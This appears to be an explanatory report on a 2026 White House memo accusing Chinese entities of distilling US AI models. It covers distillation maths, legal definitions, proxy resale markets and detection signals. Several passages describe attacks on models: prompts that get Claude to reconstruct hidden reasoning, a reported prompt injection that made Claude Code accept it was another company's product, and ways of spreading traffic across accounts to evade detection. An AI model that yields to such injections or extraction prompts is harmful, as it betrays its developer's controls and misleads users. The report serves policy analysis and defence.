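# The April 2026 White House memo accusing China of industrial-scale distillation of US AI models

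## What the memo said and what it was

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), issued memo NSTM-4, titled "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models". It accused foreign entities, most of them in China, of copying American artificial intelligence (AI) models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. The copier sends the American model many questions, through accounts that hide who is asking, and trains its own model on the replies, so it doesn't need to break into the developer's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, had complained of such campaigns in February, and with the memo the US government adopted their complaint.

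*Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, described Kratsios as President Donald Trump's chief science and technology adviser. OSTP advises the president and coordinates science policy across the government. It does not run sanctions, which the Treasury mainly handles, or the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that cannot receive controlled American goods and technology without a licence.

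Kratsios addressed the memo to the heads of federal departments and agencies. The Financial Times reported it first, as Alper and Khanna noted for Reuters, and the text circulated on social media the same day. The timing was awkward because Trump was due in Beijing on 14 May for a summit with Chinese president Xi Jinping.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. In this report, the term mainly refers to Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. The three companies keep these models on their own computers and sell access to them. A person can type into a chat window, but software usually uses an API (application programming interface), which receives prompts and returns answers without handing over the model itself. Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of one. Providers bill API customers by the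 token, so every question in a distillation campaign costs money. Providers also train their models to refuse some requests and to keep some information hidden. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its provider has trained or told it not to do.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Several Chinese companies release models this way, and American firms build on them. O'Brien cites Anysphere, the San Francisco maker of the coding tool Cursor, which acknowledged basing its latest product on a model from Moonshot AI. Moonshot is one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic had accused in February.

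Distillation means training one AI model on the output of another. In the first phase of ordinary training, a model learns to predict what comes next in a text from enormous datasets that include much of the public internet (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2026). In distillation, a developer might instead send 100,000 programming problems to a strong model, the teacher, and save its solutions. The developer then trains a second model, the student, to produce those solutions when given the same problems. The student gains some of the teacher's skill, even though its developer has never seen the teacher's parameters. Microsoft (2026), in an industry letter on open-weight models, called distillation "a widely used technique", and companies often apply it to their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

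### The accusation, claim by claim

Kratsios hedged the central charge. He wrote, as quoted by Alper and Khanna, that the US government "has information indicating" that organisations abroad, "principally based in China", are running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier systems. Press accounts tended to make the charge stronger. Reuters wrote that the White House had accused China of stealing, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) attributed the campaigns to "China-backed actors". In the quoted sentence, Kratsios placed most of the culprits in China but did not allege that the Chinese government directs or pays them. Congress also seems to have regarded government involvement as an open question. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a House bill that cleared committee the day before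 the memo would order the executive branch to document any material help the attackers received from governments.

Kratsios wrote that the campaigns rely on "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection" and on "jailbreaking techniques to expose proprietary information", and that they "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models". Proxy accounts hide who is really using the model. They give barred customers access and spread the traffic so thinly that no single account stands out. Jailbreaks draw out material that even paying customers are not supposed to see. Kratsios did not specify that material in this passage, but the most likely candidate is the step-by-step reasoning that providers often hide from users.

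Kratsios was more careful than the headlines about what the copyists gain. In the passage quoted in Defense One's *China has 'deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns' to steal US AI models* (2026), he conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", but said they let foreign companies release products that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of ...". Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions, and developers advertise their scores. The qualifiers "appear" and "select" make this mainly a claim about the market, where a buyer who compares published scores may take the cheap copy for an equal. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also read it as a warning about damage to American sales. Kratsios gives no cost figure and names no benchmark in that sentence, so nobody can check the claim as it stands.

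Kratsios wrote that distillation campaigns "allow those actors to deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models" and to undo the mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". (Those last words echo the two principles that Trump set in a July 2025 executive order for the AI that federal agencies buy.) Read strictly, "allow" means only that distillation makes this possible. Kratsios did not write in that sentence that any company had deliberately removed a distilled model's protections, and a model could also lack them because nobody trained them in.

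Kratsios called distillation a "vital part" of the competitive AI ecosystem, MeriTalk reported, and used the word "unacceptable" only for distillation aimed at undermining American research and development. According to Taipei Times (2026), AI companies similarly tolerate distillation for training smaller, less advanced systems, but their terms of use forbid using it to replicate a cutting-edge model without permission. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai also noted the acknowledgement that distillation can be legitimate, and what they saw as a softer stance toward open-source models.

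The memo contains two tests for unacceptable distillation, and they can give different results. One is authorisation, since Kratsios repeatedly wrote of "unauthorized" distillation. The other is purpose, in the phrase about undermining American research. A start-up that breaks a provider's terms to build a cheap customer-service bot is distilling without authorisation, but arguably not to undermine American research. Kratsios combined the two tests in a line about open-weight releases, writing that "there is nothing open about supposedly open models" whose makers obtained them through "acts of malicious exploitation".

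The memo closes with a warning to foreign developers who distill US models. Kratsios wrote that as detection improves, developers who build on "such fragile foundations" should place "little confidence" in how sound or reliable their models are. Axios took this to mean that the capabilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. The argument applies better to future models than to existing ones. A lab that depends on a rival's answers will struggle once the rival learns to cut it off, but better detection does not affect a distilled model that has already finished training. It could harm the next one if providers began giving suspected distillers bad answers.

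### Four commitments and no penalty

Kratsios committed the administration to four actions. It will share information with American AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale unauthorised distillation, "including the tactics employed and actors involved". It will help those companies coordinate better against such attempts. It will work with industry on best practices to "identify, mitigate, and remediate" this distillation and to build defences against it. It will also "explore a range of measures to hold foreign actors accountable". Kratsios tied these commitments to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the administration had already stated its aim of "preventing our adversaries from free-riding on our innovation and investment", as quoted by Defense One.

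The memo has little legal force. It is a policy memorandum, as The Next Web called it, not an executive order or a regulation. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* records that it took effect on issuance. The Fudan University analysts read it as requiring companies and the government to share more information, but its commitments describe only what the administration will do and place no duty on any company.

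The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy lists the memo on its website in a series of "National Science and Technology Memoranda", between one on nuclear power in space and one on research priorities. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), instead expands NSTM as "National Security and Technology Memorandum". That makes the memo sound like the national security directives that presidents sign, but Kratsios signed it, not Trump.

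The four commitments in NSTM-4 assign no agency a task and set no deadline. The memo on space nuclear power in the same series, NSTM-3, is more specific. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it directs NASA to start a programme for a lunar surface reactor to launch by 2030, and it gives OSTP 90 days to produce a roadmap of the obstacles.

Kratsios also named no company. Anthropic had done so two months earlier, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Kratsios attached no evidence either, so it is hard to know how much the memo adds to what the companies had already alleged. Its language closely follows that of Anthropic, which had written of "industrial-scale campaigns" and of acquiring capabilities "at a fraction of the cost". The memo's phrase "tens of thousands" is also consistent with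 Anthropic's figure of 24,000 accounts. An outside reader in April could not safely treat the White House and Anthropic as independent sources, though the government may well have had its own intelligence. Just Security, which favours a hard line against the Chinese laboratories, conceded after the memo came out that the debate had so far rested on disclosures by the targeted American companies.

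Opinions differ on whether the memo's vagueness about punishment was a weakness. IAPS argued that the White House should add specific accountability mechanisms and policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. An article in Just Security argued that the vagueness was useful, because a government that has not yet committed to a penalty can offer to withhold it in return for better conduct. This only works if the other side believes a penalty might come, and the article acknowledged the sceptics' point that American responses to Chinese intellectual property theft have long been disappointing.

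### The post on X

Kratsios announced the memo on X that morning in blunter terms. His post, quoted by CTV News, said the government "has evidence" of the campaigns, while the memo says it "has information indicating" that they exist. The post described their purpose as "to steal American AI"; the memo says they "extract capabilities". Kratsios also wrote, "We will be taking action to protect American innovation", a firmer commitment than the memo's offer to "explore a range of measures". Like the memo, the post named no company. Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft* shows that the post also repeated the warning about fragile foundations.

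Some of this difference comes from comparing an official document with social media. The verb still matters, because saying "steal" rather than "extract" alleges a legal wrong. Most news reports on the day led with theft, so readers saw the strongest version of the accusation first. The administration later chose its words more carefully. In a July post quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation attacks "that cross the line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation does not.

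### Six claims in one accusation

The memo and the post together contain at least six claims. These claims are largely separable, so a reader can accept some and reject others.

1. There is a recognisable difference between the distillation that every AI company practises and an "adversarial" kind. If the line is blurred, so is everything that Washington proposes to do to those who cross it.

2. Outsiders can use tens of thousands of proxy accounts, along with jailbreaks, to reach models that their providers have closed to them. This is a claim about technique and about a market in accounts, and it could be true whoever the customers are.

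3. Entities in China did it, deliberately and on an industrial scale. The best evidence lies in account records and payment trails, which the American companies hold and outsiders mostly cannot inspect.

4. The copyists gain a lot from it, enough to field products that look comparable for far less money. A campaign can be enormous and still contribute little to the finished model. Just Security granted that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory.

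5. The resulting models lack the safeguards of the originals, or leave their makers free to remove them. Researchers can test this directly wherever the makers have published the models.

6. The conduct is theft. Breaking a provider's terms of use is a matter of contract, and whether it is also theft depends on what, if anything, a company owns in the answers its model gives to a customer who has paid for them.

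## What distillation is and what makes it "adversarial"

Distillation began as a way for companies to shrink their own models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, working at Google, named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) and credited Rich Caruana's group with an earlier version. The best results came from averaging the answers of many neural networks, or from one very large network, but such a system took too much computation to run for a large number of users. So they trained that system first, as the "teacher", and then trained a small "student" network to imitate it.

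### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A network that reads handwritten digits computes a score for every possible answer, then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that is normally 1. Suppose the teacher's scores for an untidy 2 are 4 for "2", 2 for "3" and 0 for "7", ignoring the other digits. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, after rounding. At $T=2$ they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order of the answers stays the same, but the two wrong answers' share of the total rises from about an eighth to about a third.

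An ordinary training label records only that the image is a 2. The probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers also show that this particular 2 looks a little like a 3 and hardly at all like a 7, while another person's 2 might look more like a 7. Hinton and colleagues argued that much of what a teacher has learned is in the ratios between these probabilities. But when the teacher is confident, the probabilities are so small (they mention one in a million and one in a billion) that they barely affect the student's training unless the temperature is raised to make them larger.

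The student then learns by minimising a loss with two parts:

$$L = w\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i^{(T)}\log q_i^{(T)}\Big) + (1-w)\Big(-\log q_c^{(1)}\Big)$$

The $q$ values are the student's probabilities, $c$ is the correct answer, and the superscripts give the temperature. The first part is smallest when the student matches the teacher's softened probabilities. The second part gets smaller as the student gives the correct answer a higher probability at the normal temperature, $T=1$. The researchers generally got their best results by giving the second part a considerably lower weight. Softening also scales the training signal from the first part by roughly $1/T^2$, so they multiplied that part by $T^2$ to keep the two in balance. After training, the student runs at $T=1$.

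Suppose a student scores the same image 4 for "2", 0 for "3" and 2 for "7". It gets the right answer but wrongly treats the image as more like a "7" than a "3". The correct-answer part of its loss is 0.14, the same as for a perfect copy of the teacher. The teacher-matching part exceeds a perfect copy's by 0.20 at $T=1$ and by 0.62 at $T=2$, including the $T^2$ factor, so softening triples the penalty for the mistake.

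In an experiment on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. Training the smaller network to also match the large one's outputs at a temperature of 20 cut its errors to 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they adjusted one internal setting, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned the shape from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" when classifying other digits.

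### When only text comes back

A company that queries a rival's model through an API usually gets text, without the full list of probabilities behind it. At each step the teacher weighs many thousands of possible tokens, and the customer sees the one it picked. The copier therefore falls back on ordinary next-token prediction, with the teacher's answer as the text to predict:

$$L = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

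The student is trained to give a high probability to each token $y_t$ of the teacher's answer, given the question $x$ and the tokens before it. In effect, this replaces the teacher's probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 with 1, 0 and 0. Asking the same question a hundred times would recover some of the lost detail, since the second choice would appear about twelve times and the third about twice, but the copier has to pay for every repeat. Longer answers also make up for some of the loss. A worked solution of 1,000 tokens gives the student 1,000 tokens to learn to predict, covering the steps as well as the result.

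One advantage of text is that a developer can check it before training on it. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, publishes its models with the data and code behind them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute's researchers collected up to 16 answers to each programming problem from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They ran the answers against test cases and kept those that worked.

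The next-token formula is the same whether a schoolteacher, a paid expert or a competitor's model wrote the answer, so any line between adversarial and ordinary training has to depend on how the developer got the text and what it wanted the text for.

### Four uses of a stronger model

The June 2026 CNAS report *Adversarial Distillation* distinguishes four ways a developer can use a stronger model's outputs. Olmo 3 is a useful example because its developers used all four and documented them.

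Synthetic data is material that one model writes to train another. Good text on the internet is finite, so developers have a stronger model write new problems, scenarios or whole conversations. Ettinger and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to generate every part of 200,000 episodes of an assistant using software tools, including the user's requests and the tools' replies.

Chain-of-thought extraction targets the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. The student model trains on these steps, so it can learn how to reach answers as well as the answers themselves. If the provider hides the steps, the copier has to trick the model into revealing them. The Olmo team did not have to do this when it trained its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 2.3 million examples. It got most of the reasoning from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two Chinese models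 that display their reasoning steps.

For data cleaning, a developer uses the stronger model to remove duplicates, errors and weak material before training. The Olmo team used GPT-5 to filter search questions, keeping those that required a search and had verifiable answers. The team also used GPT-4.1 to write the test cases for the programming answers.

Grading is used in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting scores. The student writes several answers to one question, a grader scores each, and training makes the answers that score above average more likely. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so training pushes the student towards the first two and away from the others. A simple program can grade arithmetic, but to grade open-ended conversation the Olmo team used another Alibaba model, Qwen3 32B. CNAS gave the harder example of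 converting an entire codebase into another programming language, where only a very capable model can tell whether everything still works.

Using a stronger model to clean training data or grade answers is distillation only in a loose sense, because the student model never imitates the stronger model's sentences. It learns from examples the stronger model has selected, or from its own answers after the stronger model has graded them. Both methods still let a developer use a rival model's judgement cheaply, and they probably leave less evidence in the finished student than training on copied prose does.

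The Olmo team also found that more imitation can make a model worse. A development version of its model averaged 70.3 across a set of benchmarks. Further training on answers from Qwen3 32B, which averaged 83.2, lowered the score to 64.5. The researchers suspected that their model had already learned from better material. They then paired each of those answers with a poor one from a tiny Qwen model and trained their model to prefer the good one, and the average rose to 72.9. This preference training is a fifth use, not on CNAS's list. The results are also a reason not to judge a campaign's benefit by its size.

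### Three definitions and five conditions

Kratsios did not formally define adversarial distillation in the memo. The closest he came was the phrase "surreptitious, unauthorized distillation campaigns", quoted by Asia Times. CNAS defined it as extracting a model's capabilities at scale, through unauthorised access to American AI systems, to develop models for a foreign adversary or anyone under its jurisdiction or direction. In that definition, unauthorised access includes getting around technical, contractual, identity or geographic controls.

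The House bill on distillation uses a different term, "model extraction attack". As introduced by two members on 15 April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, defines this as extracting a closed model's capabilities, without authorisation, in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of the following: get around access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid training on the outputs.

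The three definitions mix five conditions in different proportions.

| Condition | NSTM-4 | CNAS | H.R. 8283 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of permission | Required | Required | Required; breaking a no-training term is enough |
| Deception | Part of the description ("surreptitious") | One form of unauthorised access | One of three alternatives |
| Scale | "Industrial-scale" | "At scale", with no number | Not required; volume can be evidence of purpose |
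| Purpose | Undermining American research and development | Developing models for a foreign adversary or those under its control | Training or improving any other model |
| Nationality | Foreign, "principally" in China | American systems, foreign-adversary beneficiaries | American-owned closed model; sanctions aimed at foreign parties |

The largest disagreement is over purpose, though the purpose row doesn't make this clear. Kratsios describes a hostile purpose, while the bill requires only that the purpose be to make another model. That is true of nearly all distillation, so the condition excludes very little. Officials could infer this purpose from the volume, pattern or timing of the questions.

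Definitions also differ in which foreign actors they cover. A company in China falls under CNAS's definition because China has jurisdiction over it, even without evidence that the state was involved. H.R. 8283 defines an "entity of concern" to include firms based in or controlled from China, Russia and certain other designated countries, as well as any foreign person, wherever based, who carries out an extraction attack. A laboratory in Paris could therefore qualify. A June amendment text from the House Rules Committee kept this definition.

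Under the bill, whether distillation counts as an attack depends mostly on what the model's owner permits. Training that complies with the owner's terms is never an attack, whatever its scale, but the same training can become one if the owner changes those terms. Willison (2026) highlighted a proposal from the technology analyst Ben Thompson to take this power away from owners through a law barring terms of service that forbid distillation, "for U.S. companies at a minimum".

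### Testing the definitions on hard cases

Distillation is not adversarial when a laboratory distils its own model, because the owner and the copier are the same company. CNAS mentions Black Forest Labs, which turned its premium image generator into smaller open-weight versions. The same applies to Chinese companies. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba made its smaller Qwen 3 models by distilling its largest, and none of the three definitions covers that.

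OpenAI also permits distillation by customers who pay to use its tools to make their own specialised versions of its models. That permission would not cover a customer who used the tools for something the terms forbid, even if the technique were the same.

Olmo 3 is harder to classify, although CNAS lists it as an example of legitimate distillation. Its use of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 raises little difficulty, since their makers publish them for others to build on. Its use of GPT outputs is less clear, because although the Olmo team removed examples with non-commercial or unclear licences, a dataset's licence does not settle what OpenAI allows its API customers to do with the answers. Nathan Lambert, a core contributor to Olmo 3, wrote in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that the providers' usual ban on building competing language-model products "has largely gone unenforced". Whether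 a free research model counts as a competing product is arguable. If it does, and OpenAI gave no separate consent, the project could fit the bill's definition of an extraction attack, and the American institute behind it would stay off the list of offenders only because of its nationality.

Scale would not distinguish Olmo 3 from the campaigns Washington complains of. Its 200,000 invented episodes outnumber the roughly 100,000 prompts in one extraction campaign that Google reported, though episodes and prompts are different units. Openness is a better distinction, because the Olmo team published what it did. Publication matters under the memo, which uses the word "surreptitious", but gives no protection under the bill.

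Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University ran a small, public version of what the memo describes. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) prompted OpenAI's o1 series for long chains of reasoning, even though OpenAI hides the original chains. They trained a Qwen mathematics model on tens of thousands of the results. It solved 13 of 30 competition problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. The paper's subtitle describes this as "surpassing" o1-preview. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a review of attempts to reproduce o1, points out that the teacher was o1-mini, so the student had not outperformed its teacher.

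In a separate test, the Shanghai researchers picked about 5,000 of the o1 answers, had GPT-4o mini translate them into Chinese, and ended up with 10,750 training examples in the two languages. They trained a general-purpose Qwen model on these to see whether the reasoning habits carried over to other subjects. The model's score on one set of general questions rose from 77.2 to 87.2, while its accuracy on a set of Chinese factual questions fell from 69.1 to 62.7.

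The researchers stated in a footnote that the distillation was strictly for research, citing OpenAI's terms of use, and they warned other laboratories against depending on the shortcut. Their project falls outside what the memo and CNAS describe because of its scale, since a few tens of thousands of examples is far fewer than an industrial campaign would involve. H.R. 8283 sets no minimum scale. It treats a Chinese university as an entity of concern because of its location, so the project's status under the bill would depend on whether OpenAI's terms allowed this use and whether the researchers got around any restriction to reach the model. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that supports action against large-scale copying, argued that the bill needs targeted changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research.

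An American company that breaks the same terms gets quite different treatment. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies." A US start-up could meet the bill's definition of an attack and still avoid its sanctions, which apply only to foreign parties. CNAS's definition also excludes the start-up, unless it is building the model for a foreign adversary. OpenAI could still sue the start-up or close its account, but that would be a private dispute.

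Open-weight models give developers more information than any API, but distilling them is not necessarily adversarial. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025 under a permissive licence. A developer who downloads it can read every probability the model assigns, and so can use the full 2015 method if both models divide text into tokens in the same way. A Chinese laboratory could train on it at enormous scale without meeting any of the three definitions, because OpenAI gave permission in advance. The bill also covers only closed models.

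The web is the last difficult source. People post chatbot answers on forums, blogs and code repositories, so a developer who gathers public pages will gather those answers too. The student then trains on the teacher's output by the same formula, and may even learn to call itself ChatGPT. But the developer never opened an account or queried the chatbot. CNAS's definition depends on unauthorised access and the bill's on querying, so neither covers this case. Permission to enter the system is what matters here, since the developer may never have agreed to any rule about the outputs.

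The definitions also give no clear answer when a developer works through intermediate models. Lambert describes training a specialised model on a closed model's answers, using it to generate a large body of new data, and then training another model from scratch on that data. He asks whether the final model is "distilled from GPT". CNAS warned that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil from the copy. Those later developers would not need to use an American system.

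## How tens of thousands of accounts reach a closed model

A Chinese laboratory that wants Claude's answers needs the memo's "proxy accounts" because it can't openly become a customer. Anthropic offers no commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Zilan Qian (2026), a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, wrote that a new customer needs a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. Qian also reported that in September 2025 Anthropic barred businesses more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever they operate, and that in April 2026 it began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. China's internet filter, the Great Firewall, also blocks American models, although by mid-2025 Beijing had explicitly banned only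 ChatGPT, as Qian noted in *How to Use Banned US Models in China*.

The Commerce Department does not currently treat API access as subject to its export rules, as CNAS pointed out, so a Chinese customer who gains access to Claude has broken Anthropic's terms but not necessarily an export ban. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, therefore seems to be wrong when it says in *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) that the US government bars Chinese users from Claude and ChatGPT.

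Even with permission to use a model, a distiller would struggle to send millions of requests through one account, because providers limit each account's use and watch for bulk collection. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported average about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts, which one busy programmer could plausibly reach. But Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges went through what Anthropic described as "hundreds" of accounts, which means thousands per account. The number of accounts is therefore a poor guide to how much anyone extracted.

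### Four kinds of signal

CNAS sorts the clues that can expose a campaign into four kinds. Prompt signals are the customer's questions and the model's answers. Identity signals include the account's email address, payment card and age. Network signals show where a request came from, such as a company's office or a rented server in another country. Behavioural signals build up over time and include the volume of requests, the same template appearing in many accounts, and a sudden switch to a new model when it is released.

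Suppose a laboratory wants 30,000 worked solutions to one kind of programming problem. If it sends every request from a single account, the provider can tie all four kinds of signal to one customer. If it spreads the requests evenly over 300 accounts at three companies, each account sends 100 requests and each company sees a third of the total. The names, cards and locations no longer match, but the prompts still do, because a model has to receive a prompt to answer it. A provider will notice the resemblance only by comparing accounts that appear unrelated. The three companies would have to pool their records to see the whole campaign, but CNAS found that legal and privacy constraints restrict them from sharing live signals.

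### Who can see what

A request may also pass through several businesses on its way to the model. CNAS describes six kinds of actor, each of which sees different parts of the traffic and has different reasons to act on it or ignore it.

| Actor | What it can see | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| US developer (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google) | All four signals on its own API; little or nothing when customers come through a cloud company | Protects its lead by cutting distillers off, at the cost of some sales |
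| Cloud provider (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) | All four signals for the models it serves | Earns from whichever models customers choose, and from a reputation for privacy |
| Commercial aggregator (OpenRouter) | Which customer sent each request, and where it went | Earns more the more requests it handles |
| Self-hosted router (LiteLLM) | Everything, but the distiller runs it | The distiller has no reason to report itself |
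| Transfer station | Sometimes the full conversation, sometimes only credentials or routing | Earns by hiding its customers |
| Chinese developer | Its own campaign in full | Training data, and less work for its scarce computing power |

The developer has the strongest motive to stop distillation, because a successful copy threatens its main product, but it can see only what happens on its own systems. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Web Services (AWS), the request goes to Amazon, and AWS guarantees that "users' inputs and model outputs are not shared with any model providers". Honest customers value that privacy, but it can leave Anthropic almost unable to detect a campaign on AWS. Amazon has the records but less reason to search them, because it doesn't depend on any one model staying ahead and also hosts models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

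Commercial aggregators sell one connection to many companies' models, which saves software makers from building a separate link to each. An aggregator such as OpenRouter can send requests under its own credentials, so a Chinese laboratory's traffic looks to the provider like any other traffic from that aggregator. OpenRouter offers a setting that limits requests to models whose makers allow distillation, but the customer has to switch it on. In the same report, CNAS judged that aggregators have weak incentives to police their customers and argued that their dependence on American models gives them a concrete reason to cooperate. Both could be true, and which incentive is stronger probably depends on whether model developers are willing to cut an aggregator off.

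A self-hosted router does the same job on the customer's own machine. This leaves no outside company that could tell an investigator who sent what, although the software itself doesn't conceal identity or location.

### The market in transfer stations

A transfer station is a server outside China that takes a Chinese customer's request, forwards it to the model through one of a pool of accounts, and returns the answer. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. The model provider sees only the transfer station, as Markovic (2026) reported in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*.

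Almost no one runs every part of the business. Qian described separate merchants who supply accounts, phone numbers and payment cards to the stations, which then sell access to programmers, companies and smaller resellers. When a provider bans one station, its suppliers and customers remain available to the next station. CloseAI, a large station, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses, according to CNAS.

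The trade is large and fairly open. CNAS found that the top reseller of Claude API access had more than 50,000 transactions. A ZDNet Korea column by 안광섭 (2026) says the American outlet The Information reported in October that six of some 30 firms in one Beijing office building were selling access to American models. Markovic wrote that the security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and that the count later passed 80,000. The first 10,867 relays were spread across 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so providers can't solve the problem by blocking one or two hosts.

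CNAS identified Hong Kong and Singapore as major hubs. Its researchers scanned the internet for two programs that transfer stations use and found disproportionately many copies there compared with similar open-source tools. This is decent evidence of where the servers are but little evidence about the customers. Singapore also had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026. Qian, who pointed this out, acknowledged that she herself reaches Claude from mainland China through a Singapore connection.

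Resellers often charge about a tenth of the official rate. Part of the discount comes from buying one $200 monthly plan and dividing it among several customers, since a flat plan can cost far less than the same usage billed by the token. Some accounts are paid for with stolen credit cards, though Qian could not establish how many.

Chinese AI companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them across teams of developers, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the September advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the advisory singles out StepFun for organising its access around pools of employee accounts.

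Some resellers also cheat their customers. Qian cites an audit of 17 proxies by researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, who found that many substituted other models for the ones they advertised. Access sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical benchmark, compared with about 84% through the official API. A programmer using such access would get worse code, while a laboratory would be training on the wrong model's outputs and so has good reason to test what it buys or run its own accounts.

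Besides resale and substitution, operators may profit from the conversations themselves. A station that relays full requests can store every prompt and answer. Logs from programming work are especially useful for training because they contain real engineering problems and solutions that a person has checked. Several Chinese developers told Qian's readers that operators use cheap access to attract users and make their money from the logs. Qian could not verify whether operators systematically sell the logs, or to whom. She did find public datasets of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin.

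### What jailbreaks add

A proxy account gives the distiller only what an ordinary paying customer sees, which often excludes the model's chain of thought. The "jailbreaking techniques" Kratsios mentions are mainly useful for extracting that hidden reasoning.

Anthropic said that some prompts in the campaign it attributed to DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the internal reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step. The result may be a plausible account that Claude composed afterwards rather than the hidden reasoning that led to the answer, but a student model can train on it either way. Anthropic also reported that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces in a later phase of its campaign.

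"Jailbreak" overstates some of this. A teacher might ask a chatbot to explain how someone could have reached an answer, and no safety rule would forbid it. It becomes suspicious when thousands of similar requests arrive. The September advisory also describes a more obvious trick, in which MiniMax used prompt injections (instructions designed to override a model's own) to try to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, accept that it was a MiniMax product.

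### Telling distillers from ordinary users

Qian's main objection to the memo is that it misreads this market. In her view, both Kratsios and Anthropic treated proxies as something a few Chinese laboratories had designed to extract American models, when professors, students, hobbyists and working programmers also use them. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* documents this demand among academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies who preferred Claude to domestic models for writing code.

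The objection is stronger against the memo than against Anthropic. Kratsios linked tens of thousands of proxy accounts directly to the extraction of capabilities. Anthropic did describe commercial resellers, and wrote that one network of more than 20,000 accounts had mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. The 20,000 figure therefore measures the reseller's size, and Anthropic gave no estimate of how much of the network's traffic was distillation. The customers may also include criminals. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists hacking and targeted phishing among the possible uses of such services.

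Evidence from outside the providers has the same weakness. Chainalysis found that payments from suspected Chinese-linked wallets to proxy services rise above normal in the days after an American model launch, but could not confirm why. Distillers would want the new model quickly, but so would the engineers WIRED interviewed, who were eager to try each Anthropic release.

Team Cymru's traffic figures are ambiguous too. Seventeen relays sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic's API and received about 1.4 back, a ratio of 58 to 1. Markovic reported that the volume could be consistent with automated, large-scale querying, but the researchers could not read the prompts or answers. If anything, the ratio looks more like ordinary programming, because coding tools typically send large amounts of existing code and conversation with each request and get a short reply. Distillers would expect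 relatively more text back if they were collecting long worked solutions, but not if they were using Claude to grade answers or clean data, so the figures can't rule out distillation.

Even tracing an account to an AI company doesn't show what the company used it for. The NSA, CISA and FBI reported that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development as well as for distillation. CloseAI claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, but their many programmers might simply want a better tool. If stations do sell their logs, an ordinary programmer's conversations could end up in a training set without their knowledge.

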